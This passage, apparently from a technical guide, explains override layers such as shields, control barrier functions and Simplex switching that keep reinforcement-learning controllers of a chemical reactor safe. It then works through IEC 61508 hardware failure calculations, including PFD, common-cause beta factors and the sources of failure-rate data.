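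Alshiekh and colleagues work through a similar case, a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Water flows in at up to 2 litres a second and out at up to 1, and the inlet valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. The resulting game has 602 states. The shield blocks the agent from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because the valve would then have to stay open for three seconds, and six litres might flow in while none flowed out.

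The shield can be placed before or after the agent. A shield before the agent supplies a list of safe actions, and the agent chooses from it. A shield after the agent passes a safe action unchanged and replaces an unsafe one with a fixed safe alternative. The agent can also submit a ranked list, from which the shield takes the first safe action. The position after the agent is better for a SIL claim. A list of safe actions protects the plant only if the agent's program chooses from that list, which makes the program part of the safety function. A shield after the agent does not rely on that program to block unsafe actions, and it also works with a frozen policy that was trained without a shield.

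Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield never permits a violation and that it interferes as little as possible, meaning it blocks an action only if permitting that action could lead to a violation in some environment consistent with the abstraction. Both proofs hold only within the abstraction. If the real plant does something the abstraction rules out, the algorithm counts the game as won, and the guarantee no longer holds.

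A shield that treats the environment as an adversary can also be left with no action to permit. If the coolant valve may stick in the model, the shield must assume that it sticks every time. Könighofer and colleagues therefore also describe *probabilistic shields*, which permit an action if the probability of reaching an unsafe state within h steps is at most ε, assuming the safest possible behaviour afterwards. h must be finite because an event with a small fixed chance at each step will eventually happen.

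The threshold ε limits the risk that remains if the agent behaves well after the current decision. Könighofer and colleagues give an example with four steps, at each of which the agent can take a harmless action or one that fails with probability 0.1. The specification allows a total failure probability of 0.1. The shield permits the risky action at every step because the agent could still choose only harmless actions afterwards. An agent that takes the risk all four times fails with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 0.34. Because ε doesn't limit how often a reward-seeking agent fails, an engineer can't enter it in the risk budget as if it were a miss probability.

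### Checking that a fail-safe trajectory exists

The override layer can test each action as the agent proposes it, instead of computing a table for every state beforehand. *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Thumm, Pelat and Althoff, 2023) does this for a robot arm that works next to a person. At each time step, the layer plans one step of the agent's chosen action, followed by braking to a complete stop. It calculates all the space the arm could occupy during this plan, allowing for disturbances, measurement errors and delays. It does the same for the person, using limits on human movement. If the two regions never overlap at the same moment, the arm executes the step. Otherwise, it follows the braking part of the last plan that passed.

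The safety proof is by induction. The arm starts at rest, which is safe, and never takes a step without a verified way to stop. The proof needs valid bounds on disturbances and human motion, and a state that remains safe whatever happens next. A stopped robot is usually in such a state, but in one test, buttons could become forbidden at the moment of contact, so even a motionless robot could be breaking a rule. Thumm and colleagues left the buttons out of the shield for this reason.

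For the reactor, the plan would be one minute of heating followed by full cooling. The advantage over the fixed rule is that the check can use the present state. If little unreacted material is left in the vessel, the model may show that the temperature can rise by only 1 °C a minute. From a reading of 170 °C, the peak would then be 170 + 1.5 + 1 + 5 = 177.5 °C, and the layer could permit heating that the 166.5 °C rule would block. However, the estimate of unreacted material, along with its sensors and software, becomes part of the safety function.

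*A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) describes a related method, a filter that can modify an action instead of discarding it. The filter applies the agent's input if safety can still be guaranteed for all future times, and otherwise changes the input so that the guarantee holds. The analysis relates the accuracy of the filter's model to the probability of staying safe.

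### Control barrier functions

A *control barrier function* h(x) measures how far the state x is from danger. It is positive inside the safe region, zero on the boundary and negative outside. The obvious way to stay safe would be to forbid h from ever falling, but that would stop the agent from approaching the boundary at all. Guerrier, Fouad and Beltrame (2024), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual, weaker condition:

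dh/dt ≥ −α(h(x))

Here α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, so h may fall quickly far from the boundary, only slowly near it, and not at all on it. A state that starts in the safe region therefore stays there.

The method usually assumes that the action u enters the equations of motion linearly, as dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u. The condition then becomes

L_f h(x) + L_g h(x) u ≥ −α(h(x))

where L_f h is the rate at which h would change without any action, and L_g h · u is the contribution of the action. If the agent proposes the action k(x), the layer solves a small optimisation problem:

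minimise ½‖u − k(x)‖² subject to the inequality above.

The layer outputs the permitted action closest to the agent's choice. Finding this action is a *quadratic program*, which the layer can solve in real time using fast numerical methods.

Suppose the reactor responded to the heater at once and full power raised the temperature by 2 °C a minute. With h = 180 − T and α(h) = 0.1h, the component would let the temperature rise by at most 0.1 × (180 − T) °C a minute. Below 160 °C this limit is above 2 °C a minute, so it doesn't restrict the heater. At 170 °C the limit is 1 °C a minute, which caps the heater at half power. The component would then reduce a request for 80% power to 50% and leave a request for 30% unchanged.

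This simple function fails for the real reactor because cooling takes effect only after a delay. At 175 °C, h is still 5, but the vessel may heat up by another ten degrees before the cooling works. A valid function has to account for that rise in advance. Guerrier and colleagues say a main limitation is that a suitable function can be hard to construct, and that designers often don't know how large the safe region could have been. The basic versions also need a model of the system and its surroundings.

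Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, learn the filter instead. They keep the form of a quadratic program but find its parameters by reinforcement learning, without a model of the plant. Because the form is so restricted, they can still formally certify that the learned filter keeps the system safe. In their numerical tests, it kept the system safer than either a model-based filter or an ordinary neural network, while intervening less and using less computation. An assessor would still want to know what the certificate assumes about the plant, since the method uses no model of it.

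### Switching to a trusted controller

The *Simplex architecture* replaces the whole controller when danger approaches. Engineers originally developed it for testing new, complex controllers on critical systems and for updating controllers in operation. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) lists its three parts: a high-performance controller that nobody trusts, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that decides which of them is in charge. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) states the switch as a formula:

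- u_act = u_des if the predicted next state lies in C
- u_act = u_b otherwise

Here u_des is the untrusted controller's proposed action, u_b is the backup's action, and C is the set of safe states. For the guarantee to hold beyond the next step, C must contain only states from which the backup can keep the system safe.

The backup can be very simple. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes an automatic system that keeps aircraft from hitting the ground. Its backup is a predefined manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls and then pulls up. Designers can verify the backup in advance, or simulate it during operation and return to the last trajectory that proved safe. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) use the second method in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* and prove that the system can then be safe even with an unverified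 backup. In one of their case studies, neural networks steered groups of simulated F-16 aircraft and sometimes gave unsafe commands, but these could not cause a collision.

The set C limits how permissive a Simplex design can be. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026) points out that a small certified region causes the learned controller to lose control too early. The paper enlarges the region by adapting it to the circumstances at run time and by choosing among several backup controllers.

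In the traditional design, the backup also keeps control permanently once it takes over, even after a false alarm. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) adds a way to return control to the neural controller, which is retrained while the backup is in control. In the reactor, the layer might return control once the reading has fallen below 160 °C. If it used the same threshold for taking and returning control, a temperature hovering around 166.5 °C would make the coolant valve open and close every few minutes, which would wear it out sooner.

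Many plants already have a suitable backup in the conventional controller that the agent replaced. But a company can't claim more than a tenfold risk reduction for this controller unless it builds and maintains the controller, the monitor and the switch to the standard for safety systems.

### Shields estimated from data

All the designs so far need someone to specify how the plant can behave. When nobody can, measured data may replace this specification. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces each transition probability in the model with a range estimated from samples and computes the shield for the worst values in the range. With few samples, the ranges are wide and the shield is strict. As samples accumulate, the agent recovers most of its performance.

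Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, published in April, construct a safe set from recorded transitions. They call a set Ω an *(N, ε)-probabilistic controlled invariant set* if, from every state in it, some policy keeps the system inside Ω for N steps with probability at least 1 − ε. Their procedure is as follows:

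1. Start with all states that satisfy the safety limits.
2. Work backwards from the last of the N steps. For each state and action, estimate from the data the probability of staying in the set, and subtract a margin that is larger where data are scarce.
3. Remove every state whose best action falls short of 1 − ε. Repeat with the smaller set until no more states drop out.
4. Collect fresh data that played no part in the construction, and run the calculation once more on the finished set. Put the set into service only if all its states pass.

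A set that passes the last step has the property with confidence at least η. The fresh data are essential because a set chosen to look safe on one body of data will look safe on that data again. Engineers therefore need new certification data each time they update the shield.

The guarantee can fail in two ways. The certificate may be wrong, with probability up to 1 − η. Even if it is right, the system may leave the set, with probability up to ε in every N steps. If N is 60 one-minute decisions and ε is 0.001, the guarantee permits one excursion in a thousand hours, or nearly nine a year, whereas the reactor's whole budget is 0.002 a year. To meet that budget, ε would have to be about 2.3 × 10⁻⁷, which is far lower than the records of a single plant could support.

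The method also assumes that the transition probabilities depend linearly on known features of the state and action, that the number of actions is finite, and that operation starts in a set of states already known to be safe. Hashimoto and colleagues present the linear form as a workable compromise and do not claim that it holds exactly for physical plants.

### Comparing the designs

The entries in this table are judgements about a plant like the reactor, not measurements.

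| Design | What must be modelled | Computing cost | Needless blocking | Ease of verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shield computed in advance | Every possible result of every action | High beforehand, very low in use | High if the model is coarse | Good: the finished shield is a fixed table |
| Fail-safe trajectory check | Bounds on motion and disturbances; a reachable safe state | Moderate at every step | Moderate; lower with frequent checks | Moderate: the prediction software needs proof |
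| Control barrier function | Equations of motion and a valid h | Low at every step | Low, since it trims actions | Hard to find h; the solver also needs checking |
| Simplex switch | The region from which the backup can recover | Low, unless it simulates the backup | High if the region is small | Good with a simple backup |
| Shield estimated from data | Features of the state; many recorded transitions | High at every update | High while data are scarce | Hard: the claim is statistical |

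Some methods require too much computation to be usable. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) reports that the standard exact calculation for continuous systems does not scale beyond six state variables, while its test problems had more than forty observed quantities. One alternative it used was a neural network trained to recognise danger, which greatly reduced violations but had no formal guarantee. Checking that the simulated car could still stop did provide a guarantee, because a stopped car is known to be safe. Könighofer and colleagues report that shields computed in advance can now handle models with billions of states, partly because engineers can leave out every variable irrelevant to safety.

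For the reactor, the shield computed in advance reduces to one rule, which blocks heating if the reading is above 166.5 °C. A reviewer can check this rule in a minute, and a relay could implement it without software. The more elaborate methods are justified when the danger depends on several variables at once, as when a robot arm moves around a person.

### Experiments on safety and performance

Alshiekh and colleagues tested their shields in four simulated settings. In two grid worlds, a robot had to visit coloured regions while avoiding walls, bombs or a moving opponent. The program computed the shields in 2 seconds and 0.6 seconds on a desktop computer, and only the unshielded robots received penalties. In a driving task, the shield could detect only which walls were less than 60 pixels away. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training.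 In the submarine game Seaquest, the shield prevented all violations of two rules about surfacing without changing the agent's performance. In the water tank, agents learned the best policy with or without a shield, but they learned it much sooner with one.

Könighofer and colleagues had a simulated drone deliver packages while a second drone tried to collide with it. With a shield built for the worst case, the agent never violated the safety rule and learned the task in a fraction of the time the unshielded agent needed. The unshielded agent eventually reached a similar reward, after many collisions. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares probabilistic shields with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 in a grid world with a slippery floor and lava. The shielded agents had a small number of violations. The unshielded agent earned a reasonable reward but slipped into the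 lava throughout training, so its reward was not evidence that it behaved safely.

Hashimoto and colleagues tested their data-based shield on a harder problem, because the program was not given the rules of motion. A car had to gain momentum in a valley to climb a hill without exceeding limits on position and speed. They ran two learning algorithms, DQN and SARSA, 30 times each with and without the shield.

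| Learning algorithm | Runs with no unsafe step | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| DQN, no shield | 9 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
| DQN, shield | 30 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| SARSA, no shield | 9 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
| SARSA, shield | 30 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

With no failures in thirty runs, the true failure rate could still be nearly one run in ten. The researchers also set the safety margin with a tuning parameter separate from the theory's confidence levels, so the result does not directly test the stated guarantee.

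These experiments are good evidence that the algorithms work when their assumptions hold, but weak evidence about how often that happens. The grid-world shields of Alshiekh and colleagues had an exact model. In the navigation tests of Thumm and colleagues, the shield received the precise position of every obstacle, because the simulated laser scanner could not see obstacles hidden behind others. An override layer in a plant has neither an exact model nor perfect information about its surroundings. Könighofer and colleagues list the method's advantages as guaranteed compliance with the rule during training and use, often faster learning, and complete freedom for the agent as long as it stays safe. The drawbacks they list are the same dependence on a correct model, the computation needed to produce shields for realistic systems, and the possibility that a strict shield hinders learning. They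 note that a shield can keep a system out of a state labelled "collision" but can't ensure that a camera recognises the object ahead.

### Blocking too much and missing too much

Choosing the threshold at which an override layer refuses a command means trading needless interventions against misses. A layer that refuses every command has a miss probability of zero but is useless, while one that refuses only commands certain to end in an accident will miss many unsafe commands.

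Because unsafe commands are rare, even a low rate of wrongly blocking safe commands can produce far more needless blocks than justified ones. Suppose ten of the reactor agent's 3.15 million commands a year are unsafe and the layer wrongly blocks one safe command in a thousand. It would then block about 3,150 safe commands a year, or about nine a day, which is more than 300 for each unsafe command it blocks.

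Besides losing product, such interventions can make the plant less safe if they end in a full shutdown, because shutdown and start-up are among the most dangerous phases of its operation. Operators who see nine false alarms a day also have a motive to switch the layer off. False alarms make the log a poor guide to the demand rate as well. An engineer who counts all 3,160 blocked commands as demands will conclude that the miss probability must be about 300 times lower than necessary.

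If an engineer then raises the limit for heating to 168 °C, arguing that the thermometer is rarely wrong by the full 1.5 °C, the worst-case peak becomes 181.5 °C. The temperature reaches that peak only if the thermometer reads low, the temperature rises at the maximum rate and the cooling is slow, all at once. An agent that runs close to the limit gives these conditions many chances to coincide, so the risk isn't negligible just because the product of their probabilities is small.

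Könighofer and colleagues measured the effect of such a choice. Their drone flew in wind that had a 5% chance of pushing it off course, and the shield limited the risk of hitting a building within 20 steps to 0, 0.03 or 0.05. With no risk allowed, the drone took a long detour and earned less reward in the end. With either of the other two limits, it flew between the buildings, and it kept slightly farther from them, learned faster and earned more reward than it did without a shield. Violations increased with the permitted risk. A limit of 0.03 is a sensible compromise for a delivery game, but in the reactor, a risk of 0.03 in every 20 one-minute decisions would permit about two excursions above 180 °C a day.

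A better way to reduce needless blocking is to keep the threshold unchanged and have the agent reach it less often. One method is to penalise the agent for each intervention, but Thumm and colleagues found the penalty hard to set. In one navigation task, a penalty of 0.01 made no difference, while a penalty of 0.1 made the agent avoid interventions so much that it performed badly.

Adding a second component between the agent and the shield worked better. It checks whether the agent's action would trigger the shield at any point before the next action. If so, it either tries random alternatives until one passes or replaces the action with a nearby one that does. In one test, a simulated six-jointed arm learned to reach targets near a person whose movements came from recordings. With the shield alone, emergency braking occurred in 2.5% of steps, and in up to 7.5% at the start of training. Either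 replacement method cut this to about 0.25%. Random replacement did not reduce performance, and using a nearby action reduced it only slightly. In the navigation tasks, however, random replacement worked less well because it often failed to find an action that passed.

This arrangement suits functional safety because the shield still checks every action the extra component produces. The extra component can therefore be ordinary software without a SIL, provided it cannot interfere with the shield. It also reduces the number of demands on the shield, tenfold for the arm. The permitted miss probability doesn't necessarily rise tenfold, because if both components use the same model, the unsafe actions that get past the extra component are likely to be the ones the shield misses too.

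## Calculating hardware failure

If the agent proposes ten or more unsafe actions a year, the reactor's override hardware must not fail dangerously more than 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ times an hour, or once in 500 years. Engineers cannot measure such a low rate at one plant, so they calculate it from the failure rates of the parts, the interval between tests, and an estimate of how often one cause disables several parts together.

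### One channel

A *channel* is one complete chain of sensor, computer and final elements that can carry out the safety function on its own. A channel failure is *safe* if it leaves the equipment in a safe condition, as when the heater relay switches off for no reason, and *dangerous* if it prevents the channel from carrying out the safety function. Automatic self-tests detect some dangerous failures at once, such as a broken thermometer wire that produces an impossible reading. Others, such as a coolant valve that has jammed shut, go unnoticed until a technician tests the part or the reactor needs cooling. The rate of these *dangerous undetected failures*, written λ, is the main input to the calculation.

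Suppose λ is constant and a technician tests the channel every τ hours. The probability that it has failed by time t after a test is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when λt is small. It rises from zero just after one test to λτ just before the next, so its average is half of that:

PFD = λτ / 2

Lundteigen and Rausand's lecture slides *Calculation of PFD using RBD* (Norwegian University of Science and Technology) state that this formula requires a constant failure rate, negligible repair time, and that each test restores the channel to as good as new. HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* also limits the formula to functions that face at most one demand a year and at most two per test interval.

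For an illustrative channel with a λ of 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour and a yearly test, the PFD is 5 × 10⁻⁷ × 8,760 / 2, or about 0.0022. This is in the SIL 2 band and about nine times better than the 0.02 the reactor needs behind a conventional controller. The channel is out of action for an average of 19 hours a year, but this downtime comes in rare, long outages. The channel fails about once in 228 years and then stays broken for half a year on average before a test reveals it.

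If a plant has only one such channel, the channel will therefore probably not fail during the plant's lifetime. Lundteigen and Rausand consider a component with four times this failure rate and find that about 56 yearly tests pass before one reveals a failure. In a plant with 25 of these components, one will fail about every second year on average, so a decade or so of records is enough to show whether the assumed rate was badly wrong.

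Repair time matters if the plant keeps running without protection. In another of their examples, a safety valve in a subsea well fails at a rate of 8 × 10⁻⁶ per hour and is tested every six months. Hidden failures contribute 0.0175 to its PFD. The month-long repair, which requires hiring a rig, adds another 0.0058. If operators stop the reactor during repairs, repair time adds nothing to the PFD.

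### Two channels

Suppose the engineer now adds a second channel, and either channel can protect the reactor alone. The two heater relays are in series, so either can cut the power, and the two coolant valves are in parallel, so either can admit enough coolant.

If the channels fail independently, the probability that both have failed by the end of a test interval is about (λτ)². Lundteigen and Rausand's *PFD formulas in IEC 61508* shows that a failed pair has been down for a third of the interval on average, compared with half for a single channel. The PFD of the pair is therefore (λτ)²/3, which is 0.0000064 in the example.

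Real channels share causes of failure. Two pressure sensors on the same pipe connection both go blind when solids plug it, and a technician who misreads the calibration procedure will probably miscalibrate both. The usual correction is the *beta factor*, β, the fraction of a channel's failures that come from a common cause. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, treat this fraction as one extra component whose failure disables both channels:

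PFD = [(1 − β)λτ]² / 3 + βλτ / 2

| Design | PFD |
|---|---|
| One channel | 0.0022 |
| Two channels, β = 10% | 0.00022 |
| Two channels, no common cause | 0.0000064 |

Assuming that the channels fail independently understates the pair's PFD by a factor of about 35. Common causes account for 98% of the PFD in the middle row, so the second channel reduces the PFD about tenfold, and a third would reduce it very little further in this model.

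The result depends almost entirely on β, and there is little evidence for its value. IEC 61508 estimates β from a checklist of 37 questions on matters such as separation, diversity and training. The score gives a β between 0.5% and 5% for computers and between 1% and 10% for sensors and valves. Rausand and Lundteigen report criticism that many questions are ambiguous, that nobody has explained the scores, and that fixing one or two weaknesses does not change the resulting β.

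Field data suggest higher values. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) reports a review, carried out with operating staff, of some 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. Of 279 dangerous undetected failures in shutdown valves, 68 belonged to common cause events. The report recommends a β of 12% for these valves, 15% for process transmitters and 20% for fire dampers, up from 5% or 6% in an earlier handbook. Some installations had no common cause failures in certain equipment groups while others had an excessive share, so an average may fit no particular plant. In the reactor example, increasing β from 5% to 20% raises the PFD of the pair from 0.00012 to 0.00044.

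Engineers can lower β by separating the channels or giving each one a different design. Rausand and Lundteigen note that some industries avoid using different designs because they complicate maintenance and make human error more likely.

### Frequent demands

Behind the agent, the measure is the dangerous failure frequency (PFH). For one channel this is simply λ, as Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Calculation of PFH*, derive. For two channels with common causes it is

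PFH = [(1 − β)λ]² τ + βλ

| Design | Dangerous failures per hour | Limit of 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | Fails |
| Two channels, β = 10% | 5.2 × 10⁻⁸ | Meets it |
| Two channels, no common cause | 2.2 × 10⁻⁹ | Meets it |

The single channel is therefore inadequate behind the agent, though it was ample behind a conventional controller. The pair of channels accounts for about 0.00045 runaways a year, out of the reactor's budget of 0.002. If the agent makes ten unsafe proposals a year, the override program can miss about 1 in 6,500 of them before the total exceeds that budget.

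Testing more often doesn't lower the PFH of a single channel here, because an unsafe command will probably arrive before the next test. The channel's formula therefore doesn't include τ. For the pair, testing monthly instead of yearly reduces the PFH only from 5.2 × 10⁻⁸ to 5.0 × 10⁻⁸.

Each command the override layer blocks also tests its hardware, so ten blocks a year amount to ten tests. But a successful block shows only that at least one channel works. Rausand and Lundteigen warn that without proof tests, one channel of a redundant system may have failed even though the system still responds. The override layer should therefore log the response of each relay and valve separately.

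### Adding up the parts

A channel works only if all its parts work, so its failure rate is the sum of theirs. The illustrative figure of 5 × 10⁻⁷ might divide like this:

| Part | Dangerous undetected failures per hour | PFD with a yearly test |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.0004 |
| Computer and heater relay | 0.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.0002 |
| Coolant valve | 3.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.0015 |
| Whole channel | 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.0022 |

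(The PFDs do not add up exactly because of rounding.) A perfect computer would lower the total by a tenth. With β at 10%, a second thermometer lowers the total to 4.1 × 10⁻⁷, still above the limit. A second coolant valve lowers it to about 1.9 × 10⁻⁷, which meets the limit without duplicating anything else, though it leaves little of the budget for misses. Adding PFDs is an approximation that works when they are small and the parts fail independently. Anything that all parts depend on, such as a power supply, needs its own term. The reactor needs no term for its power supply because it goes to full cooling when the power fails.

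The single thermometer remains a weak point if it sometimes gives wrong but plausible readings. With two thermometers, the layer can use the higher reading. With three, it can act when any two exceed the limit, so one faulty thermometer neither hides a danger nor stops production. The PFD is somewhat higher than with two thermometers, because the layer needs two working thermometers instead of one. The simple beta model gives the same common cause term for both arrangements, but the Norwegian research institute SINTEF doubles it for the two-out-of-three arrangement.

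### Self-tests and required redundancy

*Diagnostic coverage* is the share of dangerous failures that automatic self-tests detect. *Reliability Data for Safety Equipment* (Ottermo, Hauge and Håbrekke, 2021), a SINTEF handbook of mainly Norwegian field data, lists 1.36 dangerous failures per million hours for a pressure transmitter. Self-tests detect 65% of them, which leaves 0.48 per million hours, or 4.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, undetected. One such transmitter would use up nearly all of the 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour allowed for the whole channel in the example.

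Detecting a failure is useful only if the layer is repaired or the system is shut down before the next demand. Rausand and Lundteigen calculate that with one demand a week and a repair time of 24 hours, a demand arrives during the repair about 14% of the time. If the agent proposes an unsafe action every hour, a demand during the repair is practically certain, so the layer has to cut the heater as soon as it finds a fault.

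The self-test must also run often enough, and Ottermo and colleagues cite a recommendation of at least a hundred tests per demand. If the agent proposes ten unsafe actions a year, a test every eight hours is enough. If it proposes one an hour, the layer would need a test every 36 seconds, and the reactor's permission signal, renewed once a minute, would be too infrequent to count. Whether an engineer may claim diagnostic coverage therefore depends on the agent's behaviour as well as the hardware.

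The *safe failure fraction* also counts failures that are safe in themselves:

SFF = 1 − (dangerous undetected failures / all safe and dangerous failures)

The pressure transmitter has 0.58 safe failures per million hours in addition to its 1.36 dangerous ones, so its safe failure fraction is 75%. The second edition of IEC 61508 uses this fraction to set a minimum amount of redundancy. For complex components, including anything with a microprocessor, the highest permitted levels are:

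| Safe failure fraction | One channel | Two channels | Three channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 60% | Not allowed | SIL 1 | SIL 2 |
| 60% to 90% | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 |
| 90% to 99% | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
| 99% or more | SIL 3 | SIL 4 | SIL 4 |

With a yearly test, the transmitter's PFD is 0.0021, which is low enough for SIL 2, but on its own it can serve only a SIL 1 function because its safe failure fraction is below 90%. This rule guards against stated failure rates that are lower than the real ones. Oddly, it also favors components that have more safe failures. If the transmitter failed safely 3.44 times per million hours instead of 0.58, its safe failure fraction would reach 90% and it could serve SIL 2 alone, even though it would have just as many dangerous failures.

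For components with good field data, the standard has an alternative route that does not use the safe failure fraction. On that route, a SIL 2 function needs two channels if demands are frequent and one if they are rare. Replacing a conventional controller with an agent can make demands frequent, so that a second channel is both required by this rule and needed to meet the failure target.

### Tests that miss failures

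A technician who feeds an artificial signal into the override computer tests the computer and the valve but not the thermometer. *Probability of Failure of Safety-Critical Systems Subject to Partial Tests* (2010) notes that a perfect test can require cutting the power or stopping the flow, which operators sometimes cannot accept. Many plants therefore test shutdown valves by moving them only partway, which shows that a valve isn't stuck but not that it closes tightly.

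Ottermo and colleagues split the failure rate according to *proof test coverage*, c, the share of hidden failures that the regular test finds. The rest stay hidden until a complete test or overhaul after a longer interval T:

PFD = cλτ/2 + (1 − c)λT/2

If the reactor's yearly test finds 90% of hidden failures and a full overhaul follows every ten years, the PFD of one channel is 0.0042, nearly double the figure for perfect tests. At 60% coverage, the PFD is just above 0.01 and the channel drops to SIL 1. Failures the yearly test misses then account for nearly nine tenths of the PFD, so testing every six months would hardly help. The coverage figure usually comes from expert judgement. The formula also leaves out the harm a test can do, as one did to the high-level switch at Buncefield.

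### Where failure rates come from

*Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand* (2015) finds that several ways of modelling the same system give similar results. Failure rates differ far more from one source to another.

A manufacturer usually starts with a *failure modes, effects and diagnostic analysis* (FMEDA). An analyst lists every part of the device, looks up how often and in what ways each part fails, works out how each failure affects the device, and notes whether the self-tests would detect it. This method can estimate failure rates for a device that has never been in service.

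Such analyses often assume ideal conditions. Dearden, of Time Domain Solutions, lists what can happen to equipment on a real site: people stand on it, scaffolding strikes it, water drips on it and lightning damages it. He compares typical values from certificates and field databases for the average time between dangerous failures:

| Equipment | Certificate | Field database |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature transmitter | 2,900 years | 150 years |
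| Pressure transmitter | 1,000 years | 150 years |
| Flow transmitter | 900 years | 225 years |
| Level transmitter | 140 years | 115 years |
| Remotely operated valve | 200 years | 115 years |

These are round, nominal values, and Dearden admits that the allowances he derives from them have little scientific basis. He suggests adding 0.0033 failures a year for each sensor or valve on an ordinary site and 0.0011 for the computer. If the reactor's 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour came from certificates, these additions would raise it to about 1.4 × 10⁻⁶. Two channels would then have about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures an hour. This would still meet the limit of 2.3 × 10⁻⁷, but not if half of the budget were set aside for misses.

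Field data include damage of this kind, but they can also mix systematic failures with random ones. Ottermo and colleagues count all observed failures, including those caused by mistakes in installation or maintenance. Dearden reports that in an earlier edition of their handbook, random hardware failure accounted for only about 30% to 50% of the dangerous undetected failures of sensors and valves. Much of the failure rate used as random in the calculation therefore comes from systematic failures. Including these failures makes the forecast more realistic, but the rate then reflects the people at a site as well as the equipment.

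Failure rates differ considerably between sites. The 2021 handbook draws on 54 facilities, and its level transmitters average 1.9 dangerous undetected failures per million hours, nearly twice the 1.0 in the 2013 edition. Rates at individual facilities range from 1.1 to 7.2. The highest rate is based on only two failures and may be due to chance, but one facility with 18 failures had a rate of 1.3 and another with 12 had a rate of 3.6. Rates vary partly because level is harder to measure in some vessels than in others.

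Sites also define failure differently. *Combining field failure data*, by exida, a company that certifies safety equipment, estimates that these differences change reported failure rates by a factor of 2 to 20. exida's *My Final Element Field Failure Data Says 150 FITS* describes a user who found 150 valve failures per billion hours, while OREDA, a database shared by the oil industry, lists 2,000. exida trusted the OREDA figure because OREDA counts all failures.

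Bukowski, Goble and Harris (2021), in *Comparison of Valve Failure Rates Estimated from Field Failure Data*, compared the field failure rates of three valve models, each at a single site, with predictions from an FMEDA adjusted for the fluid, the application and the site's safety culture. One model appears twice because the safety culture at its site had changed. Rates are per billion hours.

| Valve | Failures observed | Rate from field data | 70% confidence interval | Predicted rate |
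|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft-seat relief valve, period with weaker safety culture | 1 | 268 | 183 to 905 | 226 |
| Soft-seat relief valve, period with better safety culture | 0 | 99 | 29 to 343 | 87 |
| Hard-seat relief valve | 1 | 705 | 115 to 2,378 | 661 |
| Gate valve | 0 | 523 | 155 to 1,850 | 554 |

Bukowski and colleagues conclude that the results strongly support the method. The predictions are very close to the field estimates, but the whole comparison is based on only two failures. Where none occurred, the field rate is by convention 0.55 divided by the operating hours. The intervals are so wide that a prediction several times too high or too low could also have passed. One of the three authors works for exida, which sells the prediction tool. The data do not contradict the predictions, but they do not confirm them to within 20% either.

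IEC 61511 requires failure data from similar devices in a similar environment. An engineer without such data can use a pessimistic failure rate and check whether the design still passes. In the reactor, two channels with a β of 10% stay within the limit until λ reaches about 2 × 10⁻⁶, four times the assumed value.

### The constant rate

Dividing 57 failures by 30 million hours gives an average rate whether or not the rate was constant, so the field figures provide little evidence about this assumption. Parts that wear fail more often as they age. Rausand and Lundteigen model this with the Weibull distribution, in which the failure rate changes as a power of time. If the rate rises in proportion to age, a valve's average rate over its first ten years is ten times its average over the first year. Passing a test doesn't undo the valve's wear. The usual remedy is to replace parts before they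 wear out, which keeps the failure rate roughly constant between replacements.

The failure rate also depends on how the equipment is used. A shutdown valve that stands still all year tends to stick, while one that moves every few seconds wears out its seals. exida's *Getting Realistic Failure Rate Data Part 5* rejects solenoid valve rates that were about ten times too low for process plants, partly because they came from tests that cycled the valves rapidly. The reactor's agent could move a shared coolant valve with every command, so rates for idle shutdown valves would not apply. A retrained agent might move the valve twice as often. Giving the override layer its own valve largely avoids this problem, and limiting how often the agent may move a shared valve reduces it.

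### Working hardware and a wrong rule

None of these figures includes failures caused by a wrong rule. If the reactor's temperature can rise by 3 °C a minute instead of the specified 2 °C, both channels still permit heating at a reading of 166 °C because they apply the same rule, and the temperature can then reach 185.5 °C. The channels would pass a proof test, because the technician checks that heating stops above 166.5 °C, which it does. The calculated frequency of dangerous failures stays at 5.2 × 10⁻⁸ an hour.

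## Finding faults in the specification, software and sensing

When a rule gives the wrong answer on working hardware, the failure is systematic. IEC 61508 addresses systematic failures with prescribed development methods instead of a calculated failure rate.

### Methods graded by SIL

For software, the standard has tables that mark each method as recommended (R), highly recommended (HR) or neither. A team that omits a highly recommended method must record its reasons and agree them with the assessor. These rows come from the second edition:

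| Method | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding standard | HR | HR | HR | HR |
| Design review | HR | HR | HR | HR |
| Formal inspection against set criteria | R | R | HR | HR |
| Tests that run every statement of the program | R | HR | HR | HR |
| Tests that take every branch of the program | R | R | HR | HR |
| Formal methods for the software requirements | – | R | R | HR |

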